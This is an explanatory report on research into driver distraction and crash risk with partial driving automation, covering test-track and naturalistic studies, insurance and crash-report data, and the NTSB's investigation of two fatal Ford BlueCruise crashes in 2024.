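Victor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how often drivers would make the same mistake in real traffic. Their participants knew they were in a study and had experimenters in the car, and the inflatable car did not look real. Some said hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Of the five drivers with the manual who crashed, two said they had decided not to intervene. As Volvo employees, the participants may also have trusted a Volvo more than other drivers would.

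The experiment also had no group that drove up to the object by hand, so the 28% doesn't show how many crashes the automation added. Three seconds were enough for most drivers, but a few might have crashed in manual driving too. Apart from the 16 drivers whose car drifted, each of the 76 faced only one surprise, so the experiment provides little evidence about drivers who have owned such a car for months and seen some of its mistakes.

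The 2021 analysis by Pipkorn and colleagues covers the same 76 people, so it does not replicate the result. Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022), in *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses*, used the same swerving lead car, but with automation that was fully responsible for driving and asked the driver to take over either 18 or 9 seconds before the car would have hit the object. Nobody crashed after such a request. This suggests that drivers can avoid the object when the car makes clear that they have to, but a Level 2 car can't make that request if it hasn't detected the object.

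In *Do you trust me?* (2023), a team from Virginia Tech and Ford simulated Level 3 automation in a car that approached a cardboard box. Only two of 34 drivers intervened. The others were right to wait, because the experimenters had told them they didn't need to watch the road, and the car avoided the box. The 76 drivers in Volvo's tests, by contrast, had to supervise the car. Most steered around the object, but the 21 who crashed acted too late or not at all.

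Drivers also responded late in recent studies of supervised systems. In the simulator experiment *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers first braked or steered significantly later with Level 2 automation than in manual driving, and had less time left before a collision when they did. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a study at Macquarie University in Australia in which people using automation recognised hazards more slowly than people driving by hand, and overestimated how ready they were to respond. Neither study repeated Volvo's test with new drivers, so there is broader evidence that automation delays responses than that more than a quarter of watchful drivers will fail to avoid an object in the road.

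## Recordings of drivers on public roads over weeks and months

In naturalistic studies, researchers fit cars with cameras and sensors and let people drive them on ordinary trips for weeks with no experimenter on board. The drivers on Volvo's test track, by contrast, drove for half an hour with researchers in the car. Researchers don't control the traffic in naturalistic studies, and drivers tend to switch the automation on where driving is easy, so the results depend heavily on which stretches of manual driving the researchers use for comparison.

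### Four weeks in a borrowed car

NHTSA's first study of this kind on combined systems found little sign of harm. For *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (2018), Russell, Blanco and colleagues lent ten cars to 120 people around Washington, D.C., for four weeks each. The cars were two each of the Audi Q7, Infiniti Q50, Mercedes-Benz E350, Tesla Model S and Volvo XC90, from model years 2015 to 2017. Participants got an introduction like one a dealer might give. They drove 216,585 miles, about a third of them with both speed control and steering assistance on.

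Analysts watched 15-second clips and noted anything the driver did besides driving. Drivers were doing something else in 66% of clips with neither system on, 62% with one on and 60% with both on, a difference just short of statistical significance. When they were doing something else, drivers looked away from the road 13.2% of the time with both systems on and 11.7% with neither, a difference that could also be due to chance.

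Drivers also responded quickly when the car prompted them to hold the wheel. The researchers sampled 118 prompts that came while both hands were off the wheel. Drivers reacted to 95 of them within five seconds, taking 0.94 seconds on average. The researchers also examined six cases in which the driver did not take the wheel. In all six, the driver was watching the road in light traffic, apparently waiting to see what the car would do.

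The table gives the crashes and near-crashes. None of the crashes caused injury or visible damage.

| Systems on | Miles | Crashes | Near-crashes | Both kinds per 1,000 miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 70,340 | 1 | 12 | 0.18 |
| One | 50,454 | 0 | 11 | 0.22 |
| Neither, above 40 mph | 42,431 | 0 | 7 | 0.16 |
| Neither, below 40 mph | 53,360 | 4 | 36 | 0.75 |

Above 40 mph, the rates hardly differ, but 13 events with both systems on and seven with neither are too few to show whether the true rates differ. By a rough calculation from these counts, the true rate with both systems on could be anywhere from less than half to almost three times the rate with neither.

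None of the 71 crashes and near-crashes involved a request to take the wheel. In nine of the 12 near-crashes with both systems on, the driver had to notice the danger without help and braked hard for a vehicle ahead. Drivers' quick reactions to requests therefore show that they respond well to an alert, but do not show how fast they notice a hazard the car has missed.

### Where Tesla drivers looked

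Recordings of Tesla drivers are less reassuring. Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, analysed where drivers looked before and after switching off Autopilot on highways, using 290 non-emergency cases. The recordings came from a long-running MIT project. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) lists 122 participants and 511,000 miles for that project. The 290 cases cover only a tiny part of that distance.

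Before switching Autopilot off, drivers looked at the road less and glanced away for longer than they did afterwards. Their most frequent and longest glances away were down or to the centre of the dashboard, and were unrelated to driving. Of these, 22% lasted more than two seconds, long enough to travel about 205 feet at 70 mph. Drivers did not compensate with longer looks at the road in between, and they made fewer of the off-road glances that help with driving, which presumably include mirror checks.

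Part of the difference may come from the moments chosen for comparison. Drivers who have just switched off Autopilot often have a reason, such as an exit or a lane change, and would look around more carefully than on an ordinary stretch of manual driving.

*Visual attention and steering wheel control* partly answers this objection because it also covers the moments when 16 Tesla owners switched on Autopilot in free-flowing highway traffic. Glances down and to the centre of the dashboard rose above 18% immediately afterwards, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32%. These owners evidently relaxed without first driving a long, dull stretch of road. They may have learned on earlier trips how inattentive they could be without running into trouble.

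### How habits changed over a month

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, and MIT studied how such habits form by lending Volvo S90s to people around Boston for four weeks. Drivers could use adaptive cruise control alone or Pilot Assist, which adds continuous steering. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) found that ten drivers became more likely to handle electronics or take both hands off the wheel the longer they had used Pilot Assist. With adaptive cruise control alone, they did so about as often as in manual driving, or less.

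*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers and about 8,600 miles on limited-access highways. Volvo dealers updated the software between groups, and from the second group on, Pilot Assist kept steering in places where it had previously dropped out. The table shows how much of the time drivers used their eyes and hands for something other than driving, such as a phone, the dashboard screen, food or grooming.

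| Group | Weeks | Manual | Adaptive cruise control alone | Pilot Assist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 12.1% | 7.6% | 5.7% |
| A | 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 1–2 | 12.8% | 14.7% | 7.4% |
| B | 3–4 | 9.6% | 16.3% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 1–2 | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% |
| C | 3–4 | 18.7% | 17.9% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than in manual driving, but were more distracted with it in the second half of the month. Group C was distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist from the start. This group used the system for about 26 hours on these highways, compared with about three hours for each of the other groups, and its training had stressed the system's benefits. Adaptive cruise control alone had no consistent effect. Compared with manual driving, group A was less distracted when using it,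 but group B had twice the odds of distraction in the second half of the month.

Some of these figures come from very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in weeks 3 and 4, so its 24.7% represents roughly nine minutes of distraction among ten people, nearly all of it eating, grooming and the like. Group A's time with both hands off the wheel rose from 0.5% to 6.2% with Pilot Assist, but that 6.2% was less than four minutes.

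In the 2024 analysis of group A, the odds of drivers taking both hands off the wheel in weeks 3 and 4 were 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving, though the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 88. The odds with Pilot Assist rose about tenfold over the month. In a correction to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), IIHS instead wrote that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month of Pilot Assist as at the beginning, and that number is much quoted. Group B almost never let go of the wheel. The three groups are good evidence that drivers with Pilot Assist become more distracted than manual drivers, but they give only a vague idea of how much.

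### Why the recordings disagree

Experience with the system probably explains part of the difference between NHTSA's result and the others. Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, analysed two sets of recordings from the Washington area. One came from people who owned cars with these features, according to a fact sheet from AAA (2020), the American motoring association. Drivers used to the automation were almost twice as likely to drive distracted with it on as when driving manually, while drivers with less experience of it were less likely to drive distracted with it on. Groups A and B in Boston changed in much the same way within a month. However, owners chose and paid for their cars, so they may differ from borrowers in more than experience.

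Experience can't be the whole explanation, because Russell and colleagues found no change in side activities over their four weeks. The quality of the steering may also have mattered. Participants complained most often that the steering did not keep the car in the centre of the lane, and most of the five models were not capable of doing so. A driver whose car wanders towards the lane markings still has to steer and, like those who steered in the Leeds simulator, has little time to look away. NHTSA's cars may therefore have counted as having both systems on even though the driver still did most of the steering.

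The studies also counted different side activities. Russell and colleagues included talking to a passenger, which was the most common, and looking at or adjusting the instrument panel, which may be part of supervising the system carefully. Reagan and colleagues counted only activities that occupied the eyes and hands. Including conversation could have hidden a change in more dangerous activities in NHTSA's figures, but drivers' gaze hardly changed in that study either.

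Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, compared driving with the automation on to driving with it available but off. These conditions are more alike than automated driving and manual driving in general, but drivers still did things besides driving more often, and for a larger share of the time, with the automation on. The evidence as a whole suggests that drivers look away more once they are used to a system that steers well.

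### The seconds around a takeover

Drivers often take over without any request from the car. In November 2026, Wang and Zhou, of the University of South Florida, published recordings of 16,446 such takeovers from 364 drivers and 99 car models. They made some of the recordings themselves, and volunteers sent in the rest. All came from cars with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. In about two-thirds of the clips, the car's factory system was driving and openpilot only recorded. Each clip covers the ten seconds before the automation switched off and the ten seconds after.

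Wang and Zhou analyzed 6,206 takeovers after excluding those for turns, lane changes, traffic lights and stop signs. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the automation switched off. But half of all drivers who braked or steered had a lead of no more than 0.08 seconds, and pressing the brake is often what switches the automation off. The 65.6% figure therefore reflects how the controls work more than how early drivers notice a problem.

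Their more important finding concerns time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. A car 30 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of six seconds. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch to manual control.

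A driver who has taken over still has to match the speed of the vehicle ahead. If that vehicle keeps a steady speed, time to collision starts to rise once the driver's braking exceeds the square of the closing speed divided by the gap. In the example above, that is 25 divided by 30, or about 0.8 metres per second squared, which is gentle braking. But drivers take time to press the pedal, brakes take time to respond, and the vehicle ahead may itself be slowing. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of these conflicts ended within about 2.1 seconds and about a quarter lasted more than five.

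Wang and Zhou then asked whether drivers take over when the car brakes later than a person would. They fitted a formula to 822 cases in which a driver kept following the same vehicle after taking over:

braking = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × gap^−0.22 × looming

Looming is the closing speed divided by the gap, or one divided by the time to collision. At a given speed and gap, doubling the looming doubles the braking in the formula. The study used the formula to simulate how a person would have driven the previous second of each approach, and compared this with what the car did. Takeovers became more likely as the actual looming rose further above the simulated looming. Each extra 0.01 per second of excess looming was associated with about 20% higher odds that the automation would switch off in the next quarter of a second.

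This fits drivers who watch the car and step in when it brakes later than they would, unlike the Volvo drivers who waited too long. But the measure added little to predictions from speed and distance alone. The clips contain only cases in which the automation switched off, so they would leave out a driver who never noticed the danger and never took over. Because the camera faced the road, they also don't show where the drivers were looking.

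The clips also show the hazards drivers have to catch. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those 323, the vehicle was clearly visible on the video, but the car's logged data omitted it, showed it late or did not match the video.

### Insurance claims and police records

Cars with combined systems might crash more if drivers often crash because they look away, or less if steady control of speed and steering prevents crashes. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organization of IIHS, examined insurance claims to find out whether combined systems prevent crashes that would still happen in cars with ordinary crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking.

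IIHS (2024) reported that Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property, and that neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's combined system, lowered the rate further. HLDI had concluded in an early bulletin that ProPILOT Assist was preventing crashes, but the later data did not support this. On BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017, the rate of property damage claims was 13% lower with warning and emergency braking, and 25% lower when the car also had adaptive cruise control. Adding automatic steering brought no further significant reduction.

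The 25% doesn't show that adaptive cruise control alone helps, because the extra reduction could come entirely from better emergency brakes. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, found that BMWs with adaptive cruise control also had emergency brakes that used a camera as well as radar and worked over a wider range of speeds. HLDI's recent study of Mazdas has a similar problem. Property-damage claims were 13% lower with emergency braking alone and 39% lower with the largest package of features, according to Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026). Besides adaptive cruise control, that package included lane-departure prevention, rear emergency braking and several other features.

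Most insurance claims come from low-speed roads and car parks, where few people use a combined system. Cicchino therefore used police-reported crashes in 17 states and counted only the kinds that such a system might prevent. On limited-access highways, Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist ran into the back of other vehicles 26% less often than Rogues with emergency braking alone. The difference was even larger, at 43%, on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers hardly use the system, so the highway result is not evidence of a real benefit. Lane-departure crash rates were also lower on both kinds of road. The gap on highways was widest in the dark, and Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights. Their buyers may also have been more careful drivers. For BMWs, Cicchino found no significant effect of the combined system on lane-departure crashes.

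IIHS's president, David Harkey, concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". But the same data can't show that it is harmless, because neither Cicchino nor HLDI knew whether the system was on at the time of a crash. In an earlier IIHS study that Cicchino cites, drivers used Pilot Assist for only 8% to 20% of their highway miles. If a system raised the risk of a crash by half while it was on, and drivers used it for a fifth of their highway miles, their overall risk on highways would rise by only about 10%. Cicchino's estimate for the BMWs is compatible with anything from a 32% reduction to a 17% increase, so it can't rule out an effect of that size.

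Studies of Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system, also found no harm. Leslie and colleagues, cited by Cicchino, found no meaningful difference in highway crash risk between cars with and without it. LeBlanc and colleagues found that Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than when driving manually or with adaptive cruise control alone, under similar conditions. Frequent hard braking can indicate late reactions, so this result favours the combined system, though drivers may also have switched it off when they saw trouble ahead.

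### Tesla's figures and the choice of road

Harkey told Reuters that insurance claims showed no reduction from these more advanced systems, while Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, have claimed that Autopilot improves safety (Claims Journal, *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology*, 2024). Tesla's published crash rates are lower with Autopilot on than with only its crash-avoidance features on.

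However, drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, which are safer per mile than other roads. According to Cicchino, interstates carried 26% of the miles Americans drove in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes. Interstates therefore had about a third as many crashes per mile as other roads, so a system that did nothing for safety could look three times as safe as manual driving if people used it only there. In NHTSA's naturalistic study, driving with both systems on seems to cut crashes and near-crashes by more than 60% compared with all manual driving, but that advantage disappears above 40 mph.

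Cicchino also describes an analysis by Goodall, who adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of highway driving and found a smaller gap between the two crash rates than Tesla had reported. Teslas are also hard to compare with the average American car, which is older and more likely to lack emergency braking, and whose driver may differ in age, income and driving habits. A fair comparison would need similar drivers in equally modern cars on the same roads, with the automation on and off.

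### What NHTSA's crash reports leave out

Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The rule uses a 30-second window because a system may switch itself off just before impact, as Autopilot did at Key Largo. NHTSA can use the reports to spot patterns, such as repeated collisions with parked emergency vehicles, and investigators can use them to choose which crashes to examine.

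The crash reports can't show whether combined systems make driving safer, because carmakers don't have to report how many miles people drive with the systems on or how many similar crashes happen with them off. A report that the system was on also doesn't mean that it caused the crash. The counts don't allow a fair ranking of carmakers either, because a company whose cars send it data after a crash will learn of more crashes than one that has to wait for a customer or the police to tell it. The reports also can't show what autosteer adds to the risk, because the reporting requirement doesn't cover adaptive cruise control alone, which is Level 1.

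Outsiders see even less than NHTSA does, because carmakers can ask it to withhold details as confidential. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026), Hill and Parkinson described three more fatal US crashes from NHTSA's filings and questioned how much the public could learn from the redacted records. When the account of a crash is missing, outsiders can count the crash but can't tell whether the driver was looking away, had a foot on the accelerator or believed the car would stop.

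## Ford BlueCruise crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia

After the Tesla crashes, the NTSB urged carmakers to keep combined systems off unsuitable roads and to find a better way to monitor drivers' attention than measuring force on the steering wheel. Ford's BlueCruise does both in its hands-free mode, which works only on mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps and uses a camera on the steering column to track where the driver is looking. Even so, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stopped vehicles at more than 70 mph in early 2024, eight days apart, and three people died. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) covers both crashes.

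### A stopped Honda on Interstate 10

On the evening of February 24, 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford home to Houston in the middle lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The road was straight, dry and lit, with little traffic and a speed limit of 70 mph. A Honda CR-V had stopped in his lane, probably with its hazard lights flashing. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the Texas legal limit for driving, but the NTSB could not determine why he had stopped. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver. Neither the Ford's driver nor the car had braked or steered to avoid the crash.

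The Honda was in view for the last 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds. A woman driving ahead of the Ford, in a car without cruise control, changed lanes quickly to avoid the Honda and then saw the crash in her mirror. She estimated that 5 to 15 seconds passed between the two. This is only one case, but it shows that a driver could see the Honda in time to avoid it.

The Ford had transmitted data for a ten-minute period that ended five and a half minutes before the crash. In that time, the car switched several times among manual driving, adaptive cruise control and BlueCruise. Twice, BlueCruise went from hands-free to hands-required mode and displayed a message to hold the wheel, and both times the driver applied force to the wheel within two seconds. He also told the police, correctly, that BlueCruise was on when he crashed. Mode confusion therefore probably didn't cause the crash, although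 the data don't show which of the changes he made himself. Like the drivers in NHTSA's naturalistic study, he responded quickly when the car prompted him, but the car gave no prompt about the Honda.

The driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen. Twice in the last 30 seconds before the crash, he looked away from the road for at least five seconds, and each time the car chimed and displayed an alert. The second alert came eight seconds before impact, when the Honda was about 880 feet ahead. He probably looked up about six seconds before impact, when the car sent its last data, but at five seconds he was looking at the screen again.

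The table shows his glances in those last five seconds. The distances assume a steady 74.7 mph, or about 110 feet per second.

| Looking at | Duration | Distance travelled | Distance left to the Honda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screen | 1.4 s | 153 ft | 394 ft |
| Road | 0.4 s | 44 ft | 351 ft |
| Screen | 1.6 s | 175 ft | 175 ft |
| Road | 0.4 s | 44 ft | 131 ft |
| Screen | 1.0 s | 110 ft | 22 ft |
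| Road | 0.2 s | 22 ft | 0 ft |

The car covered about 548 feet in this time, and the driver was looking at the road for 110 of them. No single look at the road lasted longer than 0.4 seconds. (One passage in the NTSB's report gives 0.4 seconds as the total, but the glances listed there add up to one second.)

The NTSB thinks looming, the growth of an object's image as it gets closer, would have been the main sign that the Honda was standing still. The size of the image is inversely proportional to distance, so the Honda's image grew by about 12% during the Ford driver's first look at the road and by a third during his second. When the second look ended, he had 1.2 seconds left before the crash.

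He also had little reason to expect a stopped car. In laboratory studies that the NTSB cites, people could recognise an obvious road hazard from less than half a second of video when half the clips contained one. When only one clip in a hundred did, viewers of brief clips missed 57% of the hazards. A nearly empty interstate at night is much closer to the condition in which hazards were rare.

A single picture from the driver-facing camera complicates this account. In the picture, taken two seconds before impact, his left eye appeared closed and his right eye only partly open. He may have been blinking or looking down at the screen. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue, but Ford did not design this camera system to detect drowsiness.

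With adaptive cruise control alone, the driver could still have looked at the screen. His last three looks each lasted less than two seconds, the maximum that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices recommend. The two earlier looks of five seconds or more seem less likely without autosteer, because he would have had to keep the car in its lane himself at about 75 mph. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said in her *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* that she often uses adaptive cruise control in her Subaru but avoids lane centering because "I will get distracted".

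### What the five-second timer allowed

BlueCruise's driver monitoring system sorts the driver's gaze into zones, such as the windshield, the central screen, the side windows and the footwells, and counts the driver as attentive only when looking at the windshield. In these cars, a driver who looked elsewhere for five straight seconds got a message and a chime. If the driver was looking at the instrument panel, where the message appears, the chime came three seconds later. A driver who still did not look up got a continuous sound and an alert they could feel, and finally the car braked to about 6 mph or to a stop.

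However, the five-second timer started again whenever the camera detected the driver looking at the windshield, even for only 0.2 seconds. (Ford says that after a look at somewhere distant, such as the floor, the driver had to watch the road for longer, but that this was unusual.) A driver could therefore look away for almost five seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without an alert. The share of time off the road would be:

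5 ÷ (5 + 0.2) ≈ 96%

Over an hour, such a driver would watch the road for about 2 minutes and 18 seconds. At 74.7 mph, the car would travel 570 feet in each cycle, and the driver would be watching the road for 22 of those feet.

The San Antonio driver looked away for 80% of the last five seconds, but his longest look at the screen lasted less than a third of the time needed to trigger an alert. The software classed him as attentive throughout those five seconds, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert.

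The NTSB calculated that the driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. This is probably an underestimate, because it includes only the two long looks that triggered alerts and the last five seconds. He may also have glanced briefly at the screen in between.

A system that counted accumulated glances, as Euro NCAP's protocol requires, could have identified this pattern. But he went back to the screen after the alert eight seconds before impact, so another alert might not have stopped him either. A longer look at the road might have helped more. If he had kept his eyes on the road for two seconds, starting six seconds before impact, the Honda's image would have grown by half, and he would still have had four seconds to brake or change lanes.

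### A phone above the steering wheel in Philadelphia

At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, a Mach-E traveling at 72.4 mph hit a Hyundai Elantra stopped in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Elantra driver had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota Prius to help. The lane ran through long-term roadworks, where the speed limit was 45 mph instead of the usual 55. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

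The Ford's 23-year-old driver had been drinking. The NTSB used a hospital test taken about three and a half hours after the crash to estimate that her blood alcohol had been 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre when she crashed, roughly twice Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08. Another test found cannabis, which may have impaired her further, though the result doesn't show when she had used it.

She was already driving at about 77 mph before BlueCruise took over the steering, and the hands-free mode had been on for less than 90 seconds when she crashed. BlueCruise therefore did not cause her to drink or speed, but it was steering for her and kept the car at 71 to 72 mph just before the crash.

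According to the monitoring system, the driver looked through the windshield for all of the last five seconds before impact, and the software classed her as attentive with high confidence. But an image from two seconds before impact shows her forearms resting on the steering wheel and a dark, straight-edged object in her left hand. The NTSB thinks this was probably a phone. Phone records show she was not on a call or sending a text message, but investigators never got to examine the phone, so they could not check whether she was using an app.

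In November 2024, the NTSB used a parked Mach-E in Dearborn, Michigan, to test whether a phone could fool the camera. Investigators matched the position of the wheel and the driver's arms to the picture from the crash. When the test driver looked at a phone held above the wheel, either upright or sideways, the system recorded that he was looking through the windshield. When he looked at a marker on top of the wheel with no phone there, it correctly recorded that he was looking at the instruments. The camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it can't see an object between the wheel and the windshield.

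This test involved only one driver in one car. It shows that the Philadelphia driver could have read her phone without getting an alert, but it doesn't prove that she did. The car had alerted her to watch the road 26 seconds before the crash, and about three seconds later it recorded her eyes on the road. The NTSB suggests that she then held the phone where it would not trigger another alert, but she may equally have held it there because it was comfortable. Investigators did not interview her and could not establish how well she knew BlueCruise.

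It is also unclear how much time she had to avoid the crash. The road's shape allowed a view of the Elantra from at least 524 feet away, or about five seconds at her speed. But a Hyundai Genesis ahead of her may have hidden the stopped cars until its driver swerved around them. The Ford stored only two seconds of data from before the impact, and the Genesis was already in the next lane when that record began.

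If the Genesis had moved aside only three seconds before the impact, the Ford driver would have had about as long to respond as the Volvo test-track drivers, 28% of whom hit the object, and she was travelling much faster. The NTSB nevertheless found that she had "adequate opportunity" to respond. That finding is most convincing for an attentive driver who kept to 45 mph with nothing in the way and would have had 7.9 seconds.

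The San Antonio crash is therefore the better evidence about the combined system. A drunk driver speeding through roadworks at night could easily have had the Philadelphia crash in an ordinary car. With adaptive cruise control alone, though, the Philadelphia driver could hardly have looked at a phone between her hands for long while steering around the bend.

### Why neither car braked for a stopped vehicle

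Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control deliberately does not slow for stationary vehicles, meaning those the sensors have never detected moving. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped vehicle, and Ford did not want the car to brake suddenly and needlessly in fast traffic. Ford told the NTSB that its way of balancing these risks was consistent with the rest of the industry.

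The owner's manual describes other limits of cruise control but does not mention this one. Drivers can't easily learn it from experience either. Cruise control can brake as usual for a vehicle that slows to a stop in front of the Ford, because that vehicle has been moving. A driver who has followed traffic to a stop many times could reasonably expect the car to stop for the Honda too. Drivers could also encounter the problem without speeding, because the limit at the San Antonio crash site was 70 mph.

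Automatic emergency braking uses the same radar and camera. It brakes only when their combined data puts confidence in a hazard at the highest of six levels, because unnecessary emergency braking is itself dangerous. In Philadelphia, the system registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, from 49 feet away, but at the lowest confidence level. The Ford requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to respond. The San Antonio car did not save this information, and the NTSB could not work out why.

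The table compares the speeds at which BlueCruise works with the speeds at which the car's other functions had been shown to handle a stopped vehicle. The tests are the ones in use when Ford built these cars.

| Function or event | Speed |
| --- | --- |
| BlueCruise, hands on the wheel | Up to 113 mph |
| BlueCruise, hands-free | Up to 80 mph |
| San Antonio crash | 74.7 mph |
| Philadelphia crash | 72.4 mph |
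| Adaptive cruise control, slowing for a stationary vehicle | Up to 65 mph |
| Euro NCAP's tests of warning and emergency braking | Up to 49.7 mph |
| NHTSA's tests of collision warning | Up to 45 mph |
| NHTSA's and IIHS's tests of emergency braking | Up to 25 mph |

The Mach-E did well in these tests. Its manual states that collision warning and emergency braking detect vehicles at any speed up to the car's maximum, though it warns that they may detect vehicles without tail lights poorly at night. But Ford told the NTSB that it did not expect current systems of this type to respond to a stationary vehicle at highway speed at night. The driver was therefore the only dependable safeguard against a stopped car in those conditions.

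Adaptive cruise control alone has the same weakness, because it uses the same rule above 65 mph, but its driver still has to steer.

A federal rule from May 2024 should eventually reduce the risk. From September 2029, automatic emergency brakes on most new cars in the United States will have to prevent a collision with a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. At speeds from 62 to about 90 mph, they will only have to activate, with no minimum reduction in speed.

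The NTSB estimated that such brakes could have slowed the car in San Antonio from 74 mph to about 39 mph before it hit the stopped vehicle. This assumes that the car started braking about 146 feet away, the distance it would need to stop from 62 mph, and braked equally hard. According to a crash study that the NTSB cites, the lower speed would reduce the probability of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%.

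### Safety functions that BlueCruise did not require

BlueCruise checked the lane markings and the driver's gaze before starting, but it did not check that the car's other safety functions were on. A driver could switch off automatic emergency braking and still use BlueCruise, even hands-free, until the next time the car started. Neither driver had done this, so it played no part in these crashes. But the design still lets a driver remove the last automatic safeguard when he or she is most likely to be looking elsewhere.

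Ford also offers Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which reads speed limits from road signs and a digital map and adjusts the car's speed to match. BlueCruise works with or without it. Drivers can set the feature to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph, which would permit 65 mph in the Philadelphia roadworks.

The Philadelphia car was going faster than that, so the NTSB concluded that the speed-limit function was off. This assumes that the camera had read the 45 mph signs. The car's map still had the old limit of 55 mph, so if the camera had missed them, the function could have allowed up to 75 mph. The NTSB thought the signs were clear enough for the camera to read, but the car did not record which limit it had detected or whether the function was on.

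Roadworks alone did not stop hands-free driving, though closed or narrowed lanes usually would. The lanes in Philadelphia were a foot narrower than normal but still wide enough for BlueCruise. Although there was almost no shoulder and less room for error, the system neither lowered its maximum speed nor shortened the time the driver could look away.

Speed made each of the other problems worse. At 45 mph, adaptive cruise control could have slowed for the Elantra if the system had recognised it in time, and the Ford would have been within the speed range in which Euro NCAP tested emergency braking. The NTSB concluded that at that speed the Ford would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

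### Probable causes and recommendations

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond to the Honda. It attributed this failure to distraction, probably by the navigation screen, caused by overreliance on BlueCruise. It also found that the Ford's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the middle of the highway, contributed to the crash.

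In Philadelphia, it again cited the driver's failure to respond. It attributed that failure to the effects of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by a phone, that stemmed from her overreliance on BlueCruise and misuse of it. Her speed also contributed to the crash, as did Ford's failure to link its speed-limit function properly with BlueCruise.

Overreliance on BlueCruise is an inference in both cases. In San Antonio, the inference rests on the driver's long looks at the screen and on evidence that he understood how BlueCruise worked. He had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. In Philadelphia, the NTSB judged that the driver's disengagement from driving was at least partly due to overreliance, but she was drunk, which makes this harder to establish.

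The NTSB made two recommendations to Ford, both for new vehicles only. The first was to redesign its driver monitoring so that it adds up short glances away from the road, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone, and alerts drivers soon enough to keep them from looking away for long. The second was to make BlueCruise work only with emergency braking on, and to set tighter limits on speeding that account for traffic and road complexity. Emergency braking was already on in both crashes, so requiring it would not have changed either one. Tighter limits on speeding could have made a large difference in Philadelphia.

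The NTSB recommended that the US Department of Transportation write guidelines for all Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds based on what the whole car can handle. It also asked for designs that keep drivers engaged, instead of only alerting them after they have looked away.

In three new recommendations, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring with the same abilities it wanted from Ford, to make cars record what their Level 2 systems were doing before a crash, and to make cars notify the manufacturer of any crash the manufacturer must report. Ford had learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, from the NTSB. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, cited these delays in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving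 Systems*.

Such delays suggest that NHTSA's data leave out some crashes. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla submitted 2,439 reports of crashes with a Level 2 system in use, about 85% of the total, while Ford submitted 35. Most of Tesla's reports came from data its cars transmitted. Ford's data programs did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed, so they were poorly suited to finding crashes.

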